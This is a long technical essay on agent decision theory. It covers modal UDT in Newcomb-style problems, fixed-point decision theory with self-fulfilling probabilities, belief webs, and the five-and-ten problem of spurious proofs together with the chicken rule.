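Both a and o are sentences of arithmetic with fixed truth values, and neither takes the other as an input, so saying that a causes o makes no more sense than saying that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. Still, o is true because of what the agent does, in a usable sense of "because". The agent's formula refers to o through the number that encodes it, and the agent chooses whatever it can prove will make o true. cousin_it calls this "logical causality".

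In a comment, Demski objects to the name "logical causality" because it suggests that one could ask what would follow from any mathematical falsehood, such as π = 3, whereas this method only handles suppositions about what the agent does. The objection is fair, and the limitation also explains why the method works, since the agent could make each supposition in the search true by choosing that action.

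### Modal updateless decision theory

The same idea extends to any finite number of actions and outcomes. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst:

```
for u in outcomes, best first:
    for a in actions, in a fixed order:
        if provable("agent() returns a" implies "the outcome is u"):
            return a
return default_action
```

The agent stops at the first proof it finds. If nothing is provable about any action, it falls back on a default.

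Soares and Fallenstein state the procedure with policies in place of actions and apply it to a blackmail case. A blackmailer who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. A policy of refusing provably leads to that outcome, so the agent refuses. There is no such proof for a policy of paying, because the blackmailer would foresee the payment and release the virus.

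In a comment on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein suggests a general definition. A *decision theory* is a list of formulas, one for each action, in which every mention of the agent or the world is inside a box. A *decision problem* is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may mention the agent's action outside a box. They differ because world() can run the agent, but the agent can't run world() without starting an endless loop, so it has to reason about world() instead. By the fixed point theorem, any such decision theory does exactly one thing in any such problem.

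### Newcomb's problem by depth

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that modal UDT tries action 1 (taking only the closed box) before action 2 (taking both). The agent considers the four conceivable payouts from highest to lowest: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. That first payout would require the predictor's call to agent() to return 1 and the later call to return 2. PA can prove that both calls return the same number, so it can prove that the agent doesn't get 1,001,000.

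This simplifies the first two tests. "If I return 1, I get 1,001,000" is equivalent to "I don't return 1", which means "I return 2". Likewise, "if I return 2, I get 1,001,000" is equivalent to "I return 1". The third test checks whether returning 1 leads to 1,000,000. It always succeeds because the proof needs only the code of world(), so the agent never gets past this test.

| Test, in order | Equivalent to | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 and beyond |
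|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(returns 1 → 1,001,000) | □(returns 2) | true | false | false |
| □(returns 2 → 1,001,000) | □(returns 1) | true | true | false |
| □(returns 1 → 1,000,000) | □⊤ | true | true | true |
| **The agent returns** | | **1** | **2** | **1** |

At depth 0 every boxed statement is true, so the agent takes the first action it tries. At depth 1, the second test succeeds and the agent returns 2, because "returns 1" was true at depth 0, the only smaller depth, and "returns 2" was false there. From depth 2 onward neither action is provable, so the agent reaches the third test and returns 1. So modal UDT takes only the closed box and gets the million.

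The agent can't prove that it will return 1, because it returns 2 at depth 1. This changes if the list of outcomes leaves out 1,001,000. The agent then starts with the million and finds a proof for it at every depth, so "agent() returns 1" becomes a theorem. PA then also proves that returning 2 leads to a million, since an implication with a refutable premise is always provable. Fallenstein points out in the comments that this is harmless, because the agent is already getting the best outcome on its list.

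The predictor in this version runs the agent's code. Suppose instead that it looks for a proof, and fills the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent returns 1. With the same list of four payouts and the same order of actions, the agent returns 1, 2, 2 and 1 at depths 0 to 3. From depth 4 onward, all eight tests fail and the agent takes its default action. Since the agent returns 2 at depth 1, PA doesn't prove that it returns 1, so the closed box stays empty. The agent gets 1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. The one-line program "return 1" gets the million, because PA proves that it returns 1.

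### When the search finds the best action

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT gets the best available outcome under two assumptions.

The first is that the problem must be *provably extensional*, meaning PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Such a problem is fair in the sense that the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on how it reached the decision. A problem always qualifies if its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes, as when a predictor runs the agent. The version with the proof-searching predictor isn't provably extensional.

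The second concerns the proof system, which must be strong enough. In a provably extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome. Let φ be the true sentence that states which outcome each action leads to. The agent searches for proofs in PA + φ, which is PA with φ as an extra axiom. PA + φ proves x exactly when PA proves φ → x, so the logic of □ still covers proofs in PA + φ.

To prove this, let a be the first action the agent tries that really leads to the best available outcome. PA + φ proves that a leads to this outcome, because φ states what a leads to and extensionality guarantees that this agent will get what any other agent would. So the search stops at a if it hasn't stopped earlier. If it did stop earlier, at some other action and outcome, the agent would take that action and get that outcome, since PA + φ proves only truths. But then either the outcome would be better than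 the best available one, which is impossible, or it would be the best available one, reached by an action tried before a, which contradicts the choice of a.

Whoever writes φ must already know what every action leads to, which may make this seem too easy. A later refinement removes most of that worry by showing that it's enough to add an axiom of the form ¬□□…□⊥, with sufficiently many boxes. This axiom is a strengthened claim that PA is consistent, and it contains no information about the problem at hand. With n boxes, it is false at all depths below n and true from n onward, so adding it makes the search ignore the early depths, where the values haven't settled. The number of boxes needed still depends on the problem.

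No single version of modal UDT is best in every fair problem. For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem that contains a calculation of what T would do in that same problem. An agent that does the same as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best one. T therefore gets the second-best outcome. The problem is still provably extensional, since every agent that takes a given action gets the same outcome.

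For modal UDT with plain PA and two actions, the calculation is the same as in the Newcomb table. PA can prove that this agent never gets the best outcome, so that outcome has the same role here as 1,001,000 has in the table. The agent returns 1 at the first depth, 2 at the second, and 1 at every depth after that. Its actual output is therefore 1, and a program that always returns 2 does better.

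If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the agent returns 2 and gets the best outcome in this case. But the strengthened agent is a new decision theory, with its own evil problem. I don't think this counts much against modal UDT in particular, since every decision theory in this framework has an evil problem, and the program that beats modal UDT does no reasoning and only happens to contain the right answer.

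The failures outside fair problems are more serious, because a stronger proof system doesn't help. In one such problem, the agent gets a good outcome if PA proves that it returns 1, and a bad outcome otherwise. A second problem is the same except that PA must prove that the agent returns 2. A program that always returns the right number solves either problem on its own, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. At depth 0 every boxed statement is true, so the agent returns the same number in both problems. If that number is 1 or 2, PA can't prove that the agent returns the other one, so the agent fails the problem that requires that proof.

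### States in place of actions

In all of these searches, "agent() returns a" is just a sentence that the agent can make true. Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes the procedure in roughly this way. The agent assumes that it takes some action, looks at what it can prove under that assumption, and if it likes what it sees, makes the assumption true by taking the action. Demski admits that this is a "weird and spooky" way to describe looking for actions with good consequences.

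A statement about the program's next state is also a sentence that the agent can make true, so it could take the place of the action:

```
for u in outcomes, best first:
    for s in states the program can enter next:
        if provable("the next state is s" implies "the outcome is u"):
            enter s
enter default_state
```

This substitution is a reconstruction, although two comments from 2010 come close to it. In one, Slepnev, replying to a reader, considered whether an agent should sometimes compare programs that lead to choices instead of the choices themselves, and couldn't say whether the proof search already covers this. The other, under *Controlling Constant Programs*, describes a choice as a "constructor for new agents", which will make further choices. A program state fits that description because, together with the code, it determines everything the program will do from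 then on, so an agent that picks its next state is picking the rest of its run.

In the state search, the agent proves only that entering s *would* lead to u, and then enters s. An agent deciding by belief must first prove that it will enter the state, as the program in the W and R example did before entering W. The state proposition is the decision target in both cases, but the state search doesn't require the agent to believe it beforehand.

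The program can now choose its plans, memories and intentions. Suppose its memory has a plan register and an answer register, and its remaining code returns whatever the answer register holds. Shortly before the end of the run, a predictor reads the plan register and fills the closed box if the register holds a 1. The program then has four states to choose from, one for each combination of plan and answer.

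| Plan register | Answer register | Closed box | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

The state search picks a plan of 1 and an answer of 2, which pays 1,001,000. An agent that searches only over its output can't deliberately choose this combination, because the result of returning 2 depends on what some other part of the code leaves in the plan register. If that value is always 2, the agent can get at most 1,000.

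This predictor is easy to fool because it reads only one register. A better one would read the whole memory and run the code forward from there. It would then fill the closed box exactly when the answer register holds a 1, and the best payout would be 1,000,000, as in the original problem. The model can represent either predictor, or anything in between, but the difference between them is lost in a description that mentions only outputs.

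The program might also be built to always copy its plan into its answer. It could then enter only the states where the two registers match, and it would get 1,000,000 even from the predictor that reads one register. But the other two states would have to be removed from the list, because PA can prove that the program never enters them. From "the program is never in state s" it follows trivially that being in s leads to 1,001,000. The agent would find this proof first, try to enter s, and end up in a different state.

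Soares and Fallenstein describe the same failure for actions. Their procedure may yield the conclusion that "Medium" would have been the best choice for a program that always picks "Low", because PA proves that the program never picks "Medium". They also take the set of available actions as given, noting that it may be hard to identify. This is rarely a problem in practice for ordinary outputs, since a program can return any number, but an agent choosing among its own states needs to know which ones its code can reach.

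Choosing among states is also harder than choosing among actions because there are far more of them. A memory of one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, while Newcomb's problem has two actions. Even with ten possible observations, two actions give only 1,024 policies, which an agent could check one by one. A practical agent would have to group states into kinds, such as "the plan register holds a 1". A kind of state leaves the rest of the memory unspecified, so its consequences depend on what the program does next. To prove those consequences, the agent may have to reason about its own later searches, which again raises the problem of proving its own consistency.

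Fallenstein's result no longer applies directly, because two programs with the same output can now get different outcomes. We can recover it by treating states as the actions. The outcome must then depend only on which state the agent enters, and the description of a state must include any code that runs afterwards. A predictor breaks this condition if it reads the agent's state from before the choice, or if it looks for proofs about the agent's state instead of inspecting it.

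If the world responds only to the program's output, the larger search gains nothing, because all the states that lead to the same output have the same value. The agent takes whichever of them comes first.

Neither search works well when outcomes depend on chance. If a predictor is right only 90% of the time and its errors are random, there is no proof that returning 1 leads to a million, and none that entering any particular state does. The agent would find no proof and take its default. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Demski suggests that the outcomes could be expected values, or lower bounds on them, which the agent would calculate from a known probability model. The agent could then still decide by proof, but someone has to supply the probabilities, including those of events that depend on the agent's own choice.

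## Choosing among self-fulfilling probabilities

An agent that faces an unreliable predictor can use probabilities instead of proofs, but it needs probabilities for its own behaviour, and these probabilities depend on what it decides. In fixed-point decision theory, the agent chooses them. Demski set out the theory in *FixDT* (2023), crediting the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant, who named it, and Sam Eisenstat.

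### Beliefs as maps

Demski starts from stories in which magic works only for those who believe in it. An agent with an ordinary prior, a fixed set of starting probabilities, either happens to believe in the magic or doesn't. A FixDT agent starts instead with a map b that takes a probability distribution p and returns b(p), the distribution the agent thinks would be accurate if it believed p. An ordinary prior is the special case where b returns the same distribution for every p, because nothing depends on what the agent believes.

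The agent then settles on a p under two constraints:

- **Epistemic constraint.** b(p) = p. The probabilities must still be accurate, by the agent's own lights, once the agent holds them. Such a p is a fixed point of b.
- **Instrumental constraint.** Among the fixed points, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility.

Consider again the states W, worth 10, and R, worth 3. Suppose the program enters W if its probability of ending up there is above one half, and enters R otherwise. Then b maps every probability above one half to 1 and every other probability to 0, so the fixed points are 1 and 0. The agent adopts 1 because it is worth 10, while 0 is worth 3. The agent can therefore use its own utilities to choose between two solutions, whereas the equivalence w ↔ □w had only one.

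The agent can't choose its probability for rain if the chance of rain is 30% whatever it thinks, because b then returns 0.3 for rain at every p, and so every fixed point has 0.3 for rain. For the same reason, the agent can't make itself happy by believing that world() returns a million. Its distribution p is part of its program state, so it is choosing among its own belief states, but only those that would be accurate if it held them.

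This approach can also handle the unreliable predictor. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's probability of taking only the closed box, and 10% of its predictions are wrong. If the agent is certain that it will take only the closed box, and does so, it can expect 900,000. If it is certain that it will take both, and does so, it can expect 101,000. Both are fixed points, so the agent chooses the one with the higher expected payoff and takes only the closed box. This result depends on b including the predictor's reaction. An agent whose b leaves it out would treat the contents of the closed box as something it can't influence, and would take both boxes for the extra 1,000.

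### Why a fixed point exists

Some maps have no fixed point. Let X be the sentence "the agent's probability for X is below one half". Any probability below one half makes X true, so b should return 1. Any other probability makes X false, so b should return 0. Therefore, no probability maps to itself. X resembles Gödel's sentence, but it refers to its own low probability instead of its own unprovability.

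Demski avoids the problem by requiring b to be continuous, so that a small change in p makes only a small change in b(p). With a single event, we can graph b from 0 to 1 and compare it with the diagonal, where b(p) = p. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Since the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where they meet is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to many events if the space of distributions is compact.

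For the sentence X, a continuous b could fall steeply from 1 at 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, with a fixed point at 0.5. This b isn't quite accurate, because X is false when its probability is exactly 0.5. Demski's defence is that b represents the agent's own account of how the world reacts, and that continuity limits how finely the agent can know itself. Alternatively, b could return a range of values at a jump, in which case Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under a weaker condition than continuity.

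Neither theorem provides a way to find a fixed point. SMK pointed out in *All of SMK's Comments + Replies* that an agent might never reach one by deliberating. Demski replied that the agent has to search exhaustively or use some other procedure that is sure to produce one. One shortcut is to start with a guess and apply b repeatedly. The standard condition that guarantees this will work is that each application brings any two distributions closer together, but under that condition there is only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose.

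### Actions without an action category

So far the agent seems to decide twice, first picking its probabilities and then using them to pick an action. Demski removes the second decision by wiring a robot's motor directly to the robot's belief about the motor. The motor might turn on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its turning on, or whenever that probability is above some threshold. Either rule works because it has a fixed point with the motor on and another with it off. When the robot adopts the first, the motor turns on without a further decision.

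An action is then a part of the world that reacts to the agent's probabilities. Demski compares typing to a general deciding where to station troops. The fingers react to what the writer expects them to type, as the troops react to where the general expects them to go. Observation works similarly, since a hypothesis can use information about the world to push the agent's probabilities toward what is observed. An input is therefore anything that influences the probabilities, and an output is anything they influence.

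*On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that if an agent models itself well enough to predict its next action, the prediction amounts to a decision, because the agent is modelling the thoughts that produce the action. A commenter objects that someone who knows exactly what a chess program will do can still ask what would happen if it made another move. The author replies that if a reasoner knew every logical consequence, assuming a different move would make the system inconsistent, and anything would then follow.

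FixDT partly avoids this difficulty because the agent compares whole, self-consistent distributions and doesn't need to suppose something it has already refuted. But b still has to describe what would happen under beliefs the agent will never hold, and the agent needs some way to obtain b.

### Learning what one controls

If a programmer has to write into b that the motor reacts to the robot's beliefs, dropping the list of actions gains little. Demski wants the robot to find this out for itself, but argues informally that it often can't.

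The argument uses a "true" map, b_true, which returns the real chances of events given what the agent believes. Demski admits that this is metaphysically questionable. If the agent could try various p and see b_true(p) each time, learning the map would be ordinary curve fitting. But the agent sees only events, such as the motor turning on, not their probabilities.

The agent therefore keeps several candidate maps and takes their weighted average. This works well when the maps encode different information. Suppose one map encodes only that event X₁ has probability 1/5, and another encodes only that X₁ and X₂ always occur together. Each map changes p as little as its information allows. Any weighted average of the two then has fixed points only where both events have probability 1/5.

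The agent learns by giving more weight to maps that adjust a probability toward the actual outcome. For example, if p gives an event a probability of 1/2, a map returns 1/3, and the event doesn't happen, that map gains weight.

Now suppose that b_true has a good fixed point and a bad one, and that the only rival hypothesis is

b_false(p) = ½p + ½p_bad

which moves any distribution halfway to the bad fixed point. If b_false has enough weight, the average of the two maps no longer has the good fixed point, so the agent settles on p_bad. There the two hypotheses agree, since both return p_bad, and no outcome can favour one over the other. The false hypothesis is never penalised for ruling out the good fixed point, because the agent never goes there.

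Demski compares this to a known weakness of futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by prediction market. Someone who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the bet is large enough to stop the option from being chosen, the prediction is never tested and the bettor gets the money back. Demski thinks decision markets, a design by Caspar Oesterheld, may be the best remedy, but has no proposal for combining them with FixDT.

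### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some fixed points are more promising than others. A fixed point is *attracting* if repeated application of b_true brings nearby probabilities closer to it, and *repelling* if it drives them away. Let x now be the robot's probability that its motor will turn on. The table compares three ways of wiring the motor, each starting from x = 0.6.

| Chance that the motor turns on | After one step | After two | After three | Attracting | Repelling |
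|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ + ½·∛(2x−1) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0 and 1 | ½ |
| x | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none | none |
| ½ + ½(2x−1)³ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ½ | 0 and 1 |

The cube-root and cubic motors have the same three fixed points, but attraction and repulsion are swapped, which affects what the robot can learn. Suppose its hypotheses average 0.9. The cube-root motor turns on with probability 0.96, so hypotheses that pull the average up toward 1 tend to gain weight. The cubic motor turns on with probability 0.76, so the same hypotheses tend to lose weight, even though 1 is a fixed point. Demski concludes that an agent may be able to learn attracting fixed points, though not b_true in general. However, the attracting points may be much worse for the agent than the repelling ones.

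Attraction doesn't always protect the agent from the false hypothesis either. Take the cube-root motor, let "on" be the good outcome, and let b_false halve any probability of "on". If b_true and b_false have equal weight, the only fixed point of their average is 0. The robot believes the motor will stay off, it does, and the weights never change. If b_true starts with 90% of the weight, the average has a fixed point at about 0.92. The motor then turns on about 97% of the time, while b_false gives it only 46%, so b_false soon loses influence. The robot can't reach the good outcome if b_true starts with less than 60% of the weight.

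A commenter under the post doesn't see this as a real problem. The commenter argues that if some absurd stunt would create utopia, nobody would find that out either, and we don't blame decision theory for it. Demski accepts the comparison as long as the agent would never try the stunt, but adds that exploring is harder in FixDT, because an agent can confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in only by exploring beliefs that violate the epistemic constraint.

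The equal-weights example supports both of them. To try x = 1, the robot would have to hold a belief that it considers inaccurate, since its own average then gives the motor a 75% chance of turning on. This breaks the rule that made its numbers count as beliefs, but the robot can't find out what it controls without breaking it. One trial would be enough, because the motor would turn on, which b_true had given a probability of 1 and b_false a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the weight of b_true would rise to two thirds, and the robot could then settle on a fixed point near 0.69 without breaking the rule again.

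A reviewer commenting on *FixDT* goes further and asks what is so bad about keeping to attracting fixed points. The reviewer also sketches a version of the theory that runs over time, which Demski had left out. In this version, an agent watches two systems, A and B, each of which is either up or down at every step. The agent believes that it controls one system and that the other is a fair coin, and it gives equal weight to the two hypotheses about which is which. The system it controls responds like the cube-root motor.

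Suppose the agent wants both systems up. At first, the highest probability of "up" that it can consistently adopt for either system is about 0.68. If it controls A, then A comes up about 85% of the time and B half the time. Suppose A comes up and B comes down. This result is about six times as likely if the agent controls A as if it controls B, so the weight of the correct hypothesis rises from 50% to 85%. The agent can now adopt a probability of 0.89 for A. With more evidence, this probability approaches 1, and the agent gains nearly full control of A. With the cubic response, the only fixed point at the start is one half for both systems, so the agent has no choice to make.

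This is good evidence that an agent can learn what it controls in at least one natural case. The case is favourable, though, because the two hypotheses make different predictions at the probabilities the agent picks, so the agent can tell them apart by ordinary observation. That wouldn't work for Demski's b_false, which agrees with the truth at exactly the point where the agent ends up.

### Borrowing from active inference

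Actions that follow from beliefs also appear in active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kulveit describes the brain as constantly trying to predict its sensory inputs. In active inference, much the same machinery can also produce action. Someone might believe that they'll be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, and they can reduce the prediction error by picking up the cup. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* treats agents as predictors that reduce surprise by interacting with the world, and applies the same idea to goals, including self-fulfilling ones.

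FixDT and active inference share the idea that an agent's motor outputs depend on what it expects them to be. Active inference also biases the agent's beliefs toward success, and Demski considers whether this bias would help with learning.

The skew could be built into the motor. A motor that copies the robot's probability makes every probability a fixed point, which leaves the robot little to learn from. If the motor first moves the probability a tenth of the way toward "on", then 0.6 becomes 0.64, and the only fixed point left is 1. The robot loses the ability to keep the motor off, but this doesn't matter if it never wants to. However, the motor's design has to encode that "on" is better. Demski calls this "actuator decision theory", and notes that one might as well have the motor make the best decision given the robot's beliefs, which returns to classical decision theory.

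Another option is to skew the beliefs instead. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts help cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. If its reporters simply forecast the previous week's count, 100 runs become 105, then 110, and after ten weeks about 163. The network's executives tell the reporters to forecast 10% below the previous week's count. The count then falls by about 5.5% a week, since 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945.

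This works only if the viewers believe the forecasts. Once they notice that the forecasts have been lowered, they can scale the numbers back up, and the runs will grow as before. Demski also asks in what sense the lowered numbers are still probabilities, since nobody is trying to make them accurate. The example shows that FixDT depends on how the world gets access to the agent's probabilities. The map b covers reactions to p, but a predictor that reads source code could react to b itself, and Demski leaves open how to handle the resulting regress.

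### Belief webs

A LessWrong post of June 2026 adopts Demski's account of action but drops the search for the best fixed point. It describes an agent as a "belief web", in which each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours but the whole web may not be consistent. Actions are the beliefs that come true because some actuator responds to them. For example, the nervous system detects the belief "I will move my arm" and moves the arm.

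The actuator may also be the agent's own later self. If the agent will remember its present intentions and try to carry them out, forming an intention differs from acting only in degree. This comes close to treating one's own later program states as decision targets, although the post doesn't mention program states. It also offers an explanation of procrastination. To act, the agent must expect to take the action as well as believe it's a good idea, and old habits or a poor opinion of itself can keep that expectation low.

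The author's complaint about FixDT is that the agent has to find every fixed point before it can do anything. Active inference seems to offer an alternative by treating a goal as a belief that the agent holds at an artificially high probability. The post tests this with a runner who might train for a race. The chance of winning is 0.36 with training and 0.04 without, and the runner starts out 25% likely to train. The overall chance of winning is then

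0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12

Now the runner sets the belief "I will win" to 0.28 and adjusts the chance of training to match. It has to rise to 75%, since

0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28

The runner is now more likely to train, and because the belief about training is self-fulfilling, this is a real gain. The author still objects that someone who wants to win should train with certainty, and that the 75% is arbitrary. The author attributes this figure to the runner's initial probability of training, but if the chances of winning with and without training stay fixed, the target of 0.28 alone determines it. The author also objects that no probability of training makes a target above 0.36 consistent, so a runner who aims at 0.5 would have to distort other beliefs, such as how much training helps. The ideal target is 0.36, but to set it the runner must already have worked out the best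 achievable chance of winning.

The author therefore replaces fixed targets with *drives*, small forces that pull a probability upward. A drive on "I will win" barely moves the two conditional chances, because the runner's evidence holds them in place. Nothing holds the chance of training in place, since any value would prove accurate, so it can rise to nearly 1, and the chance of winning rises to about 0.36. A fully rational agent would be the limiting case in which the drives are vanishingly small compared with the pull of the evidence, so that the agent's desires determine what it does without distorting its beliefs about the rest of the world. The author credits this idea to the researcher Davidad.

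The author concedes that a belief web may get stuck in a poor equilibrium because, unlike a FixDT agent, it cannot jump to the best one. He or she tentatively suggests that the agent might explore a hypothetical without interference from its present beliefs, then gradually shift probability toward it. A commenter proposes giving the web many more dimensions than its decision problems have, so that it can always move toward something better. The author is partly persuaded, but replies that a web with more beliefs can also be trapped by them in more ways.

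The motors in the table suggest how serious this is. The runner's belief about training works like the motor that copies x, where even a tiny drive can move the probability from one end to the other. Near 0, by contrast, the cube-root motor turns on with only about a third of the probability the robot assigns, so a drive that adds 0.01 at each step would leave the robot stuck at about 0.015. The attraction that makes a fixed point learnable in Demski's theory also keeps a belief web from leaving it.

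## Whether an agent may foresee its own choice

A program that enacts a belief proves which state it will enter before entering it, and a FixDT agent can be certain in advance that its motor will turn on. Many proof-based agents are deliberately designed to lack this foresight, because an agent that can prove what it will do might also prove absurd things about the options it won't take, and choose badly as a result.

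### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is deliberately trivial. A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. agent() returns 5 or 10, and world() returns the same number. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10:

```
def agent():
    if provable("if agent() returns 5, world() returns 5; and
                 if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0"):
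        return 5
    return 10
```

Call the quoted sentence s. It looks false, since the $10 note is worth $10. But PA proves it:

1. Suppose s is provable.
2. Then the search succeeds and the agent returns 5.
3. world() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of s true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of s is true as well, because an "if" sentence with a false premise is true.
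5. So if s is provable, s is true. This argument used only the code of the two functions, so PA can carry it out, and □s → s is a theorem.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves s.
7. The agent finds a proof of s and takes the $5.

This is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but its conclusion that taking the $10 leads to nothing is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

Since world() returns whatever agent() returns, s is equivalent to "agent() returns 5". The agent therefore takes the $5 exactly when it can prove that it will, just as the program in the W and R example entered the worse state because it could prove that it would. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* illustrates the mistake with a starker case, in which someone resolves to kill themselves if they can prove that they will, and otherwise to drink coffee. By Löb's theorem they kill themselves, even though a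 proof that one will do something is no reason to do it.

In the informal story people often tell, an agent knows that it maximises money and infers that if it took the $5, the $5 must have been better. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, which the agent would refute by taking the $5. That objection seems right about the informal story, but the proof above doesn't need the claim, because it relies only on what the code does when a search succeeds.

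### How much of this is careless code

The same post objects, more convincingly, that this agent isn't really trying to maximise anything, because its programmer made it look for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and act on it. If the code first checked whether the $10 provably beats the $5, it would find a short proof based on the code of world() and take the $10. Modal UDT also takes the $10, because it checks the best outcome first. Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof of s exists, not that a particular search will find it, so a program that gave up early enough would also take the $10.

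So in this world, careless code is to blame. But spurious proofs also turn up in agents that nobody has rigged. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives this example:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if provable("if agent() returns 1, world() returns 10"):
        return 1
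    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so returning 1 would yield 10. The agent can't prove this, because PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. More surprisingly, PA proves that returning 1 leads to 0. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then it has found a proof that returning 1 leads to 10. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent returns 1, that world() therefore returns 10, and that PA is therefore consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so world() returns 0.

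The post argues that we should trust our intuition that 0 is not a real consequence of returning 1. This seems right, since the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on what one program returns. The agent would avoid this mistake with a stronger proof system that had the consistency of PA as an axiom, because it would then prove that returning 1 leads to 10. But the example shows that a sensible search order isn't enough to make every provable "if" sentence a reliable guide to what would happen.

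### Playing chicken

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent does whatever it has just proved it won't do. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out the proofs for an agent of this kind, crediting the ideas to Slepnev and Nesov. Applied to the two notes, it looks like this:

```
def agent():
    if provable("agent() returns 5"):   return 10
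    if provable("agent() returns 10"):  return 5
    if provable("$5 leads to a and $10 leads to b") for some a > b:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule. The third is the test that went wrong before, now applied to any pair of numbers. We can work out the agent's behaviour by depth.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that succeeds | "returns 5" is provable | "returns 10" is provable | none |
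| The agent returns | 10 | 5 | 10 |

At depth 0 everything counts as provable, so the first test succeeds. At depth 1 only the second test succeeds. By depth 2 the agent has returned each number once, so neither "returns 5" nor "returns 10" is still provable. The third test also fails, because depth 0 requires b to be 10 and depth 1 requires a to be 5, so a isn't greater than b, and the agent takes the $10.

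Nisan's lemma covers the general case. If PA remains consistent when we add the axiom that PA is consistent, then PA proves neither that the agent takes the first action nor that it takes the second. The agent therefore never carries out its threat. So no action has two different provable payoffs, because PA could combine the two proofs into a proof that the agent doesn't take that action. Nisan uses this to show that the agent picks the better of any two fixed payoffs.

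The rule breaks step 2 of the spurious proof. A proof of s no longer guarantees that the agent returns 5, because one of the chicken tests might have succeeded first. To rule that out, PA would have to prove that there is no proof of the agent's action, and therefore prove its own consistency.

The numbers a and b must be fixed before each search. Nisan asks what would happen if the agent instead looked for a proof that *some* suitable numbers exist. Whichever note the agent takes, the "if" sentence about the other note is true for any number, so there is always a pair with a greater than b. The agent would therefore always find a proof and take the $5.

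The obvious drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent can't foresee its choice. Nisan's agent is a formula that no computer can evaluate. Nisan explains in a comment that it can't be a program, because PA can prove what any halting program returns. A real program can only ensure that no proof of its action exists within its search limit.

The protection is also incomplete. Suppose we add the chicken rule to the agent whose payoff depends on the consistency of PA. If it first checks for a proof of "returns 2", it returns 1 at depth 0, where PA counts as inconsistent and the payoff is 0. The proof it needs doesn't exist, so it still gets 5. If it first checks for a proof of "returns 1", it returns 1 at depth 1, where the payoff is 10. The proof then exists, and the agent gets 10. The agent's payoff therefore depends on the order of the two tests, for no reason connected to the decision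 itself.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. In a logical inductor, simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a trader can deter the agent from an action by betting that it will turn out badly, as a bettor can in futarchy. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet is never tested and the trader can repeat it in the next round. The counterpart of the chicken rule is for the agent to take each action at random now and then, which provides some evidence about all of them. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes bad actions, which Nisan's agent only threatens to do.

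### Enacting a state

According to *Pitfalls with proofs*, an agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs if it would obey a proof that it takes a certain action. An enactment instruction requires the agent to obey every such proof. Each of the seven steps remains valid if we replace "agent() returns 5" with "at step 40,000 the answer register holds a 5". Löb's theorem applies to any sentence, so choosing states instead of actions does not protect the agent from spurious proofs.

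Ranking the states in the code helps if the programmer already knows their values. Let T be the state of holding the $10 and F the state of holding the $5. A program that tries T first works like the one that tried W first, and it foresees its choice without harm.

The problem returns if the program has to work out the ranking itself. Suppose it ranks F first if it can prove the comparison "F leads to 5 and T leads to 0", and ranks T first otherwise. It then enters the first state on the list that it can prove it will enter. If the comparison is provable, the program ranks F first. The comparison is equivalent to "the program ends up in F", so the program can prove that too, and it enters F. The comparison is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The program ranks its options and then ends up with the $5.

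Even if the program ranks its options correctly, once it has proved that it will enter T, it can also prove that entering F leads to a million dollars. An ordinary program could compare its options first and prove its choice afterwards. This is impossible in the idealised model, because a theorem doesn't become provable at a particular moment. The comparison would have to use only some of the proofs, such as those that take the code of world() as given but leave the agent's choice open. For the two notes, such proofs give the right values of 5 and 10. In Newcomb's problem they would also need the fact that both calls to agent() return the same number, which holds whatever the agent chooses. This restriction is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have worked out which proofs it should allow in general.

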